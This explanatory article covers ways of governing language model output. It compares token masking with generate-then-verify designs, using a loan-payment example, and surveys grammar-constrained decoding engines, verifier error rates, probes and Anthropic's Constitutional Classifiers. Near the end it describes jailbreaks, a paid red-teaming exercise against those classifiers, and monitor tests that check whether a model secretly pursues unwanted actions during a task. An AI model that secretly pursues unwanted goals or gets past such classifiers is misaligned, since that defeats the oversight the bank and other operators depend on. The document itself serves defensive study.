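# Generate-then-verify architectures for governing language model output

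## How a language model's output can be checked or constrained

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Businesses and public bodies use such models to answer customers, fill in records and write code, and they need the output to follow rules. A reply may have to be data that other software can read, leave out insults or private details, or state a sum of money correctly. Output governance here means enforcing rules on what a deployed model's output may contain, what it must look like and what it must not get wrong. Training changes the model itself so that good behaviour becomes more likely, whereas governance acts on each response. Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, in *Foundation Models as Guardrails* (2025), note that an operator can update or replace the governance layer around a model without retraining the model.

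There are two main ways to check or constrain a language model's output. In the first, a second model or an ordinary program judges the finished draft before the user sees it. In the second, a program removes forbidden options while the model is writing, so the model cannot produce a draft that breaks the rule. The choice depends largely on whether removing options makes the model reason worse and whether a second model can judge complicated reasoning.

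### A loan question

To illustrate both designs, suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant what the monthly payment would be on a £12,000 loan over three years, at a nominal 6% a year compounded monthly, and whether to take the loan. The bank has four rules. The response must be valid JSON, a plain-text data format that other programs can read. The payment must be a positive amount with two decimal places. The response must not make a personal recommendation, and the payment figure must be correct.

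The correct figure comes from the standard repayment formula. A nominal 6% compounded monthly is 0.5% a month, and there are 36 payments, so each payment is

12,000 × 0.005 ÷ (1 − 1.005^−36) = 60 ÷ 0.164355 = £365.06

The assistant's draft gives £393.33 instead. It charges 6% on the full £12,000 in each of the three years, which makes £2,160 of interest, and divides the total of £14,160 by 36. Lenders call this flat interest. Here it overstates the interest by about £1,000, because the customer owes less after every payment. The rest of the draft is fine. The JSON is valid, the amount has two decimals, and the answer to the second question lists things to consider without telling the customer what to do.

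### How a model writes

A language model generates text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. Its vocabulary is fixed and usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model takes all the text so far, including the question and any of the answer it has already generated, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

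*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support assistant with only four possible next tokens. The last column below adds to the paper's numbers a mask that would apply if the assistant had no permission to open order records.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability with the first token masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.637 | 0 |
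| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.202 | 0.556 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.142 | 0.391 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.019 | 0.053 |

The simplest way to pick a token is to always take the most probable one. More often, the system samples a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the assistant would look up the order about 64 times in 100 and deny the request about twice. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. At a temperature of 0.5 the first token's probability rises to 0.869, and at 2 it falls to 0.453. Because sampling is random, the same question can get a different answer on a second attempt, so asking again is worth trying. It also means that a model that rarely breaks a rule will still break it every day if enough customers use it.

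Once the system has picked a token, it adds that token to the text and scores the options for the next one. This loop never deletes earlier tokens. If the model writes numbers digit by digit, both £365.06 and £393.33 are still possible after "3", but after "39" the model can no longer write the correct payment, £365.06. In ordinary prose it could then write a correction, but a JSON number cannot contain one.

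How much an early mistake matters depends on whether the model later corrects it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, wrote that solutions which "veer off-course quickly become unrecoverable". Newer models write out long working, called a reasoning trace, and sometimes correct their mistakes. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, tested how reliably they do so. They had two small reasoning models continue from correct working for competition mathematics problems, with the statement of the answer removed, then repeated the test with the answer's value inside the working changed by 1 or by 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for the other. Both models had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and stronger ones may well recover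 more often. Even a harmless opening word can affect the reasoning. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) forced the reasoning on school arithmetic problems to start with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and found that its average length varied with the word. A difference in length does not establish a difference in accuracy, but a mask forces tokens in the same way.

Governance happens either at each step of generation or at the end because there are too many possible responses for anyone to list the permitted ones in advance. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens.

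### Two designs

The first design is generate-then-verify. The model that answers the customer, called the generator, writes a complete candidate response, and the system holds it back while a verifier judges it. The verifier may approve the response, which releases it, or send it back for regeneration, with or without a note on what was wrong. For the loan draft, the note could explain that the payment assumes flat interest. Alternatively, an editor may change only the faulty part, which in the loan draft is a single number. Software for all of this is available. In the toolkit described in NVIDIA's *Output Rails*, a separate model call decides whether a response should go out. The documentation of Guardrails AI, another toolkit, lists several reactions to a failed check and illustrates them with the output "damn you!". One reaction sends the generator an error message and asks again, up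 to a set number of times. Another edits the output to "you!", which passes the check but is not a useful answer. A third returns nothing, which is also the natural last resort when repeated attempts fail.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz et al., 2026) describes the general procedure for token masking, the second design. Before each token is generated, a program checks which tokens in the vocabulary could follow the text so far under the rules. The system sets the probability of every other token to zero and samples from the rest, so there is no draft to reject. In the table above, the permitted tokens split the forbidden token's probability in proportion to their own. Masking needs no second model and, according to Wang, Wang and Nie (2025) in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, adds little work for the model itself, whereas a verdict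 from a second model requires another model call.

This works only if a program can apply the rule to unfinished text. The bank's four rules differ sharply in this respect.

| Rule | What a check requires | Can a mask enforce it? | The £393.33 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | The grammar of JSON | Yes | Passes |
| Positive amount, two decimals | A pattern of digits | Yes | Passes |
| No personal recommendation | The meaning of the sentence | Not reliably | Passes |
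| Correct payment | The loan formula and its inputs | Only if a program already has the figure | Fails |

The first rule is a format constraint, a rule about the shape of the output, and a mask can guarantee it as long as the model has room to finish. A mask can enforce the second rule just as easily, by blocking minus signs and all-zero amounts and requiring digits, a decimal point and exactly two more digits. But the wrong figure, £393.33, fits that pattern as well as the correct one, £365.06. The bank could add a validity constraint, a rule that excludes answers known in advance to be impossible. This would rule out any payment of £333.33 or less, which could not repay £12,000 with interest in 36 months, but it would still allow £393.33.

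Recommendations are hard to block by masking words because advice has no fixed vocabulary. A mask that removes "should" would block the harmless "you should compare the total cost" but allow "this loan is a great fit for you". Whether a sentence is a recommendation depends on what it means as a reply to the customer's question, so the check has to interpret the sentence in that context.

A mask could force the digits 365.06 only if a program had already calculated the payment, and then the program would be answering the question. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained models to mark calculations in their text, and a calculator replaced the models' results with its own. This removes arithmetic errors, but it would not have corrected the loan draft, which used the wrong formula. A calculator given the flat-interest expression would still return £393.33. For a loan on standard terms, the verifier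 can be an ordinary program that applies the right formula to the amount, rate and term and compares the result with the draft. Many customer questions have no such formula, and for those the bank would have to rely on a second model's judgement.

### Two kinds of error

A verifier can err by accepting a bad response (a false acceptance) or rejecting a good one (a false rejection). Suppose the bank's assistant drafts 1,000 responses and people later determine which were good.

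| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Bad responses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad responses that the verifier accepts, 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of good responses that it rejects, 45 out of 900, or 5%. A customer would care most about the chance that a released answer is wrong, which is 20 out of 875, or 2.3%. That chance depends on the generator as much as on the verifier. If only half of the drafts had been good and the verifier's two rates had stayed the same, it would have released 475 good and 100 bad responses, and 17% of the released answers would have been wrong. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that error rates describe a verifier in isolation, and that judging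 the combined system also requires knowing the generator's accuracy.

Researchers use "false positive" for two opposite errors. In research on checking answers, a positive is an acceptance, so a false positive is a bad answer that the verifier accepted. In content moderation, a positive is usually a flag, so a false positive is a harmless response that the filter blocked. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

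Verifiers differ in whether they more often reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports figures for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Such a checker may reject a correct answer because it compares strings of characters, and the answer says "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These figures come from research on training models, where an answer key usually exists, whereas a bank's verifier has no key. They still show why a single accuracy figure is not enough, since it combines the two kinds of error. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models checking their own answers to questions about medical images, the odds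 of a verifier error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

An operator can often reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Stricter filtering blocks more toxic text but also more harmless text, as Nguyen and colleagues note. The bank would probably choose to be strict, because a false acceptance shows a customer a wrong payment, while a false rejection causes a delay and a second attempt. A badly designed mask also causes false rejections, but these are harder to count because the model never drafts the good sentences that the mask rules out.

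### Where the designs came from

Masking in its present form owes much to work on database queries. *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) presented a system for turning English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Earlier systems that confined models to valid queries needed a special vocabulary or a specially built model, but PICARD worked with an ordinary language model. At each step, a parser checked the most probable tokens. If a token broke the rules of SQL or named a column the database did not have, the parser set its score to minus infinity, which made its probability zero. Without PICARD, 12% of the largest model's queries failed to run; with it, 2% were unusable. Even in the best configuration, about a fifth of the queries did not return the right result.

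A month later, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier for school arithmetic problems, although others had ranked model outputs before. Their generator wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem, a second model estimated the probability that each was correct, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. A model of 6 billion parameters with a verifier slightly outperformed one of 175 billion without, a gain roughly equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in model size. This verifier only ranked candidates and could not reject them all, which a bank's verifier must be able to do. Its training labels also depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct. Performance improved with more candidates up to about 400 per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the larger search was finding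 wrong solutions to which the verifier gave high scores.

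## The case for constraining each token as it is generated

Token masking avoids the weakness Cobbe and colleagues found, because it uses no verifier to judge finished responses. The model cannot write a response that breaks the rule, and it writes the response only once.

The makers of masking programs, usually called engines, base their case on that guarantee. A prompt can ask for valid JSON, but prompting makes errors rarer without ruling them out, according to *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026). The makers also say that enforcing the guarantee adds little work to generation. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), the paper behind the engine Outlines, makes this claim, and *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor to the engine XGrammar, puts the added time near zero.

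An ordinary program can also check finished JSON without making mistakes, so for this rule either design can keep invalid output from the customer. Masking has the advantage of wasting no drafts. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a test from the makers of a third engine, Guidance, had a model with about 1 billion parameters write JSON to match thousands of real-world specifications. Without a mask, its output was valid for 38% of the medium-sized specifications and 13% of the large ones. A system that checked and retried would have thrown away most first drafts for both sizes. Stronger models make fewer such errors, so masking saves fewer drafts with them.

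A mask can also restrict the calls a model writes to other software. Maninger and colleagues had models write calls to web services and automatically turned each service's published specification into a mask. Putting the documentation in the prompt reduced the number of invented addresses and arguments, while the mask eliminated illegal ones. The mask also raised the share of fully correct calls by an average of 209% or 143%, depending on how much of the call the prompt already contained.

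### From a schema to a mask

The operator states the rule as a schema, which lists the fields a JSON response must have and what each may contain, or as a grammar, which is a set of rules that defines every permitted text. The engine compiles this into an automaton, a set of states with transitions between them. Each character moves the automaton from one state to another, and the text may end only in certain states, called accepting states. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) explains how the automaton determines the mask. A state is live if some continuation leads from it to an accepting state, and dead otherwise. The mask permits only tokens that lead to a live state.

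If the payment in the loan question must be at least £1 and have two decimal places, the part of the automaton that handles the amount has five states.

| Amount so far | Permitted next characters |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 9 |
| Whole pounds, such as 393 | 0 to 9, or a decimal point |
| 393. | 0 to 9 |
| 393.3 | 0 to 9 |
| 393.33 | The comma or bracket that comes after the amount |

Tokens often contain several characters, and the engine has to check all of them. After "393", for example, it permits the token ".33" but not ".333". Testing the whole vocabulary this way at every step would take seconds, according to Bhat and colleagues, when generation allows only milliseconds. Willard and Louf instead worked out the permitted tokens for every state in advance and stored them in an index, so the engine only has to look them up during generation.

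JSON as a whole needs a more powerful automaton, because brackets can be nested to any depth and must close in the right order. Engines handle this with a pushdown automaton, which keeps a stack of the brackets still open. Whether a closing bracket is permitted then depends on the stack as well as the state. For each state, XGrammar sorts the vocabulary into tokens that are always permitted, tokens that are never permitted, and a small remainder that depends on the stack, so it only has to check the remainder during generation.

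Each step of generation then runs as follows:

1. The engine updates the automaton with the text so far and looks up the permitted tokens.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The engine sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This is called renormalising.
5. The system samples a token and adds it to the text. If the token is the marker that ends the response, generation stops.

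As a formula, the probability of a token t after masking is

P_mask(t | text so far) = P(t | text so far) × 1[t is permitted] ÷ Z

The term in square brackets equals 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z is the total probability the model gave to all the permitted tokens. Suppose the loan response has reached `{"payment": ` and the model gives these probabilities to the next token:

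| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.10 |
| £ | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| " | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| about | 0.05 | No | 0 |

Here Z is 0.50, so masking doubles the probability of both permitted tokens. If the model without masking would give the correct amount, 365.06, in 30% of responses and the incorrect flat-interest amount, 393.33, in 15%, masking raises those figures to 60% and 30%, as long as it removes nothing else along the way.

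The mask also cuts amounts off at two decimal places without rounding them. Dividing £14,160 by 36 gives 393.333…, so after "393.33" the model might well continue with another 3. The mask removes that token, and the amount stops there. A model that was about to write 365.067 would produce 365.06 instead of the correctly rounded 365.07.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of the doubling in *Constrained Decoding*. For a fixed prompt and fixed working, masking divides the probability of the correct answer by the product of the Z values at each step in generating that answer. No Z can be greater than 1, so masking the final answer never makes the correct answer less likely, provided that the rule permits the correct answer.

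Bhat and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to prove that an engine called GreatGramma correctly enforces output rules. After any text that can still be completed, GreatGramma permits exactly those tokens that keep a valid completion possible, and it permits the end marker only when the text is complete. While writing the proof, they found and corrected a bug in the published design that could let a response end in the middle of an element. The proof assumes that extra white space never changes the meaning of the text. That assumption suits JSON but may not hold for Python or YAML, where indentation matters.

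The guarantee does not cover responses cut off by the length limit. A grammar that allows nested brackets lets the model keep opening new ones, so a response can reach the limit with its JSON unfinished even though every token was permitted.

### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues divide constraints by what they restrict.

| Type | What it restricts | Example from their experiments | Example for the loan |
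|---|---|---|---|
| Format constraint | The shape of the output | An "answer" field that may contain any text | Valid JSON with a "payment" field |
| Validity constraint | Answers known in advance to be impossible | A competition answer must be a whole number from 0 to 999 | The payment must be more than £333.33 |
| Reasoning constraint | The working | The working must begin "Let's think step by step" | The working must state the monthly rate before the payment |

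A format constraint is the safest, because the answer field can still hold any answer. A validity constraint relies on knowledge about the question and is only as good as that knowledge. The bank's minimum of £333.33 assumes that every loan carries interest. If the bank later offers an interest-free loan of £12,000 over 36 months, the correct payment is exactly £333.33, and a mask that requires more would prevent the model from writing it. The customer would receive valid JSON with a payment figure that is too high. A verifier with the same faulty rule would keep rejecting the correct draft, but the bank would have a record of the rejections, which the mask does not provide.

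The proof that masking cannot hurt does not apply to reasoning constraints, because it assumes that the working is fixed. The effect of these constraints depends on which lines of working they allow. A mask that makes the model write down a monthly rate of 0.5% and 36 payments would steer it towards the standard formula, while one that makes it write "total interest = amount × rate × years" would commit it to the flat-interest mistake. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues found mixed results for constraints of this type, and note that an operator seldom knows in advance which working will turn out well.

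### Rules that a mask cannot express

To apply a mask, a program must tell from unfinished text whether a permitted ending is still possible. For many of the rules an operator cares about, a permitted ending is nearly always possible. For example, "you should take" could continue as "this loan", which is a recommendation, or as "time to compare offers", which is not. There is no reason to apply the mask at that point, and the sentence is nearly complete by the time its meaning is clear.

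Rules about the response as a whole are also hard to enforce with a mask. The bank may want every response to address both of the customer's questions, or to avoid contradicting itself. The model could still satisfy the first rule later on, however the response begins, so a mask could only withhold the end marker until the second question has an answer. That would require a program that recognises answers.

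Constraining tokens cannot guarantee that a value is true, because a wrong value can still have the right format, as the £393.33 draft showed. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores value accuracy separately from schema compliance because a response can pass on one and fail on the other.

The usual way to make a mask restrict meaning is to ban a list of words. Like the ban on "should", such a list blocks some harmless sentences and lets through paraphrases of harmful ones. An automaton can catch other spellings and capitalisations of a word, but it cannot list every way of expressing an idea.

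In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) show how readily a model can find other words. They masked the model's most probable choices whenever it was about to start a new word, which forced it to phrase things differently. One model with 12 billion parameters still got 81% of school arithmetic problems right. Other models lost much of their accuracy, but a ban on a few words is far milder than this test. On a set of programming tasks, almost every score fell to zero, because a model can't replace "return" in Python with a synonym as it can replace "therefore" with "so" in English. Masks control content well in code, database queries and JSON because these languages offer few other ways to write the same thing.

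### How masking shifts probabilities

Even when a mask expresses the rule perfectly, it can change which of the permitted responses the model tends to write. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If the model continues freely, responses that start with A follow the rule only 1% of the time, while those that start with B always follow it.

A mask permits both A and B because each can lead to a valid response. The model therefore starts with A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it into one of the valid endings, which it had given a total probability of only 1%. Rejection sampling instead lets the model write freely, discards invalid responses and tries again.

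| | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a free continuation is valid | 0.01 | 1 |
| Probability of a valid response | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| Share of responses with rejection sampling | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| Share of responses with masking | 90% | 10% |

An unconstrained attempt is valid with probability 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109, so rejection sampling needs about 9.2 attempts on average for each valid response. But it preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid responses, while masking nearly reverses them.

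This is consistent with the proof that masking cannot make a correct answer less likely. If the correct answer starts with B, the model writes it 10% of the time with or without the mask. But the proof compares masking with a single unchecked draft, and masking does much worse than checking drafts and trying again.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked it for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that permitted only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. The model gave 0 and 1 about equal probability as the first digit, and whenever it chose 0, the mask forced it to write 00000. Under the mask, only 30% of its strings ended in 1.

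The size of the distortion depends on how often the model would have broken the rule. If a free continuation from A were valid 95% of the time, rejection sampling would yield A in 89.5% of responses and masking in 90%, a negligible difference. A prompt that clearly describes the required format therefore removes most of the problem for a model that follows instructions well. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) conclude that this distortion causes only a minor part of the accuracy loss under format rules.

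### Grammar-aligned decoding and its successors

Park and colleagues gave the name grammar-aligned decoding to the task of sampling valid responses in the proportions that rejection sampling would produce, without its cost. The correct probability for each token is proportional to

P(t | text so far) × c(text so far, followed by t)

where c is the chance that the response will end up valid if the model continues freely from that point. In the example, c is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. Masking amounts to replacing c with 1 wherever a valid ending exists at all. Computing c exactly would mean adding up the model's probabilities over every possible continuation, which is not feasible, so every practical method estimates it.

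Their own method, ASAp, learns the estimates from earlier responses to the same prompt. It starts with ordinary masking. Suppose the first response goes through A. The engine records how much probability the model gave to the tokens that the mask removed, and lowers its estimate of c after A from 1 to 0.01. For the next response, A has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B has a weight of 0.1, so the model starts with A 8.3% of the time. This small example needs only one correction, but in a real grammar each response gives information about only one of very many paths.

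Park and colleagues tested ASAp on 36 problems in program writing and sentence parsing, drawing 2,000 responses for each. On one problem, ASAp wrote a correct program 1,588 times and plain masking 12 times. On another, where ASAp's estimates improved slowly, it succeeded 69 times and masking 363 times. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same set of problems. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can be slow to improve because it has to come across each kind of error before it can allow for it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the response. ASAp's first response to any prompt is ordinary masked output. Because a bank's customers each ask a different question and need one answer, the bank would have to draft many responses to every question to benefit from ASAp.

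Later methods try to sample from the same distribution with less computation. Princis and colleagues (2025) describe two families in *TreeCoder*. Sequential Monte Carlo methods write several responses side by side, and at intervals copy the more promising ones and drop the others. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods start with a complete valid response and repeatedly rewrite it from some point onwards. After each rewrite, they keep either the new version or the old one, following a rule that gradually brings the results closer to that distribution. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), which takes the second approach, notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before its estimates start to converge. All these methods still generate several times as much text as the customer will see.

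Two papers from 2026 move the extra work to before deployment. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write 1,000 responses for each grammar without a mask and recorded which were valid. They used these to train a very small statistical model that estimates c from the state of the automaton and the next token. On 12 of 14 grammars for short formulas, this method came closer to the target distribution than plain masking. It took an average of 2.5 seconds per response, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp, which they limited to 100 samples per grammar, was further from the target than plain masking on 11 of the 14. The new method's advantage was less consistent on database queries, with an improvement on three of four. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself to work within the grammar, which gives up one advantage of masking,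 that the operator does not have to change the model. On one task it scored 0.55 with a single response, compared with 0.34 for plain masking and 0.24 for a Sequential Monte Carlo method with ten parallel responses.

### What current engines can do

A rule holds by construction only if the engine has compiled it correctly. Geng and colleagues tested whether engines do this on 9,558 real JSON schemas, excluding the simplest and the largest from their main experiments. For each engine, they recorded how many schemas it accepted and how many of those led to valid output. For three of their collections, the table shows the share of all schemas that led to valid output.

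| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |

The open engines all ran with the same small model. OpenAI's figures come from its own model, so they are not directly comparable. They are low because its engine accepted only 13% of the medium schemas and 9% of the hard ones. Of the schemas it accepted, 92% and 100% respectively led to valid output. Outlines mostly failed by timing out, because it took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process some common features of JSON Schema. The makers of the winning engine ran the test, using versions of the engines from early 2025.

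An engine that accepts a schema but enforces something else is worse than one that rejects the schema, because the operator isn't alerted to the problem. In a separate test with 45 categories of JSON Schema features, Geng and colleagues found that XGrammar let some invalid output through in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. The opposite fault, blocking output that the schema allows, appeared in 18 categories for Llamacpp, 16 for Outlines, 7 for Guidance and 5 for XGrammar. An operator who uses a mask therefore still has good reason to run the finished JSON through a standard validator, which takes very little compute. The validator catches invalid output that the engine let through, but it can't detect valid output that the engine blocked.

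Speed has improved since then. In the 2025 test, an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 milliseconds per token on function calls without a mask and 30 with Llamacpp or Outlines. Outlines also needed 3.5 seconds to compile each schema. With Guidance, the model took 6 milliseconds per token, less than without a mask, because Guidance skips the model whenever only one continuation is permitted. In the loan response, for example, the name of the "payment" field is fixed, so the engine can fill it in without running the model.

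Compiling grammars became a bottleneck when models began to work as agents that call software tools, because each request may come with a different set of tools and so need a new grammar. Li and colleagues simulated requests that each drew 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No two requests had the same grammar, but about 96% of the parts recurred, so XGrammar-2 stores and reuses compiled parts. It compiled grammars for tool calls in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar, and total response times stayed within 6% of unmasked generation. It can also leave ordinary text unmasked and apply a grammar only after the model writes a particular tag, such as the start of a tool call.

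Other recent work supports the same conclusion. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025), which introduced GreatGramma, reports that earlier methods needed tens of minutes to prepare common grammars and that GreatGramma is almost 18 times faster. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unmasked generation for Java, Go and Python as well as JSON.

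Reliability is less settled. When Li and colleagues ran llguidance, an engine from the Guidance project, inside a popular model-serving program, one small model returned empty outputs and another drifted from English into other languages. Like the 2025 comparison, these results come from a competitor.

Operators who rent a model over the internet have less choice of engine. Masking needs access to the model's token probabilities, and in 2023 *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* ruled out services such as OpenAI's because they did not give that access. Providers have since built masking into their services, but customers can use only the rules that the provider supports. For the Anthropic and xAI models that Lee and colleagues tested, the only supported format was JSON.

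## The case for a second model that approves or blocks a response

A verifier can enforce rules about meaning that a mask cannot express. It reads the complete sentence, and the customer's question if the operator includes it. The operator can state the rule in ordinary English. For the bank, a usable first version would be "do not tell the customer whether to take the loan."

Keeping the verifier separate from the generator also has practical advantages. The bank can change a rule without retraining the generator, or switch generators and keep its rules. The verifier doesn't restrict which tokens the generator can use while writing its working and its answer, so the check cannot interfere with the generator's reasoning. A verifier that reads only text also works with rented models whose providers support token masks only for JSON.

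In return, the bank gives up the guarantee that a mask provides. The verifier is usually a model itself, so it sometimes approves bad responses and blocks good ones. It also adds cost and delay. The case for this design therefore depends on how much operators have reduced these errors, costs and delays.

### What a verifier reads

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on examples labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It reads text and produces a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier never receives the rules. It infers them from the labels, so a new rule requires new examples and retraining the classifier, although the generator does not change.

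A prompted judge is a language model that receives the rules and the response and writes a judgement. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, works this way and writes out its reasoning before its conclusion. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes putting the rules in the model's standing instructions, with an added line that makes the reply end in either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" so that software can read the decision. The operator can change a rule by editing a document. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released rules for protecting teenagers as ready-made prompts.

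A probe reads the generator's internal activations, which are the numbers the generator computes at each of its layers as it processes a token. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The sigmoid function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the generator computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

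| Verifier | Reads | Produces | To change a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Text | A score | Make new examples and retrain it |
| Prompted judge | Text and the written rules | A written judgement | Edit the rules |
| Probe | The generator's activations | A score | Make new examples and retrain it |

A probe lacks some of the independence that makes a second model attractive. It works only with the generator whose activations it was trained on, so a new generator needs a new probe. A bank that rents its model has no access to the activations and would depend on the provider for a probe.

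What a verifier can catch also depends on how much of the conversation it reads. An input classifier reads only the prompt, and an output classifier reads only the response. Suppose a customer asks "Is this loan right for me?" and the assistant answers "Yes." Each is harmless alone, but together they break the bank's rule. An exchange classifier can catch this because it reads the prompt and response together. Some verifiers also read the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes UK AI Security Institute tests of whether monitors could catch a model secretly doing something unwanted during a legitimate task. Monitors that read only the model's actions were much less reliable than those that also read its reasoning.

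### From a score to a verdict

A program turns a score into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold. Suppose a classifier gives "this loan is a great fit for you" a raw score of 1.2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.77. The system blocks the sentence at a threshold of 0.5 and releases it at 0.8. Lowering the threshold reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. A judge that writes only "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" has no threshold to adjust, unless the operator can obtain the judge's probability for each word. Without those probabilities, the operator has to make the rules stricter or looser.

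One way to choose a threshold is to first decide how many false rejections are tolerable. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds for an input and an output classifier. They discarded every combination that flagged too much harmless text, then chose the one that caught the most attacks. One of their limits allowed refusals in ordinary multi-turn conversations to rise by at most half a percentage point.

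### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic already trains its Claude models to refuse such requests, but a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around that training, can still succeed. The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need reliable help with all of them.

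They built the classifiers in four steps:

1. They wrote a constitution, which is a list in plain language of permitted and restricted kinds of content. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the example is that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A model without safety training wrote prompts and responses for every category on the list.
3. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks.
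4. They fine-tuned an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, together with a stock of harmless text.

This method keeps the convenience of written rules while using a trained classifier, which takes little compute to run. Anthropic covers a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new examples. The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of restricted content, because without it the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests.

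The output classifier scores the response after every token, estimating whether the complete response will be harmful. The system stops the response as soon as one score passes the threshold. Because the system cannot undo a stop, the highest score so far determines the outcome. The classifier therefore learns at first from its score at every token, and training gradually shifts the emphasis to the highest score.

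Sharma and colleagues red-teamed a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get it to answer ten forbidden questions. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safety training. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered in even half as much detail as that model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test showed that strong protection was possible, but not that it was usable.

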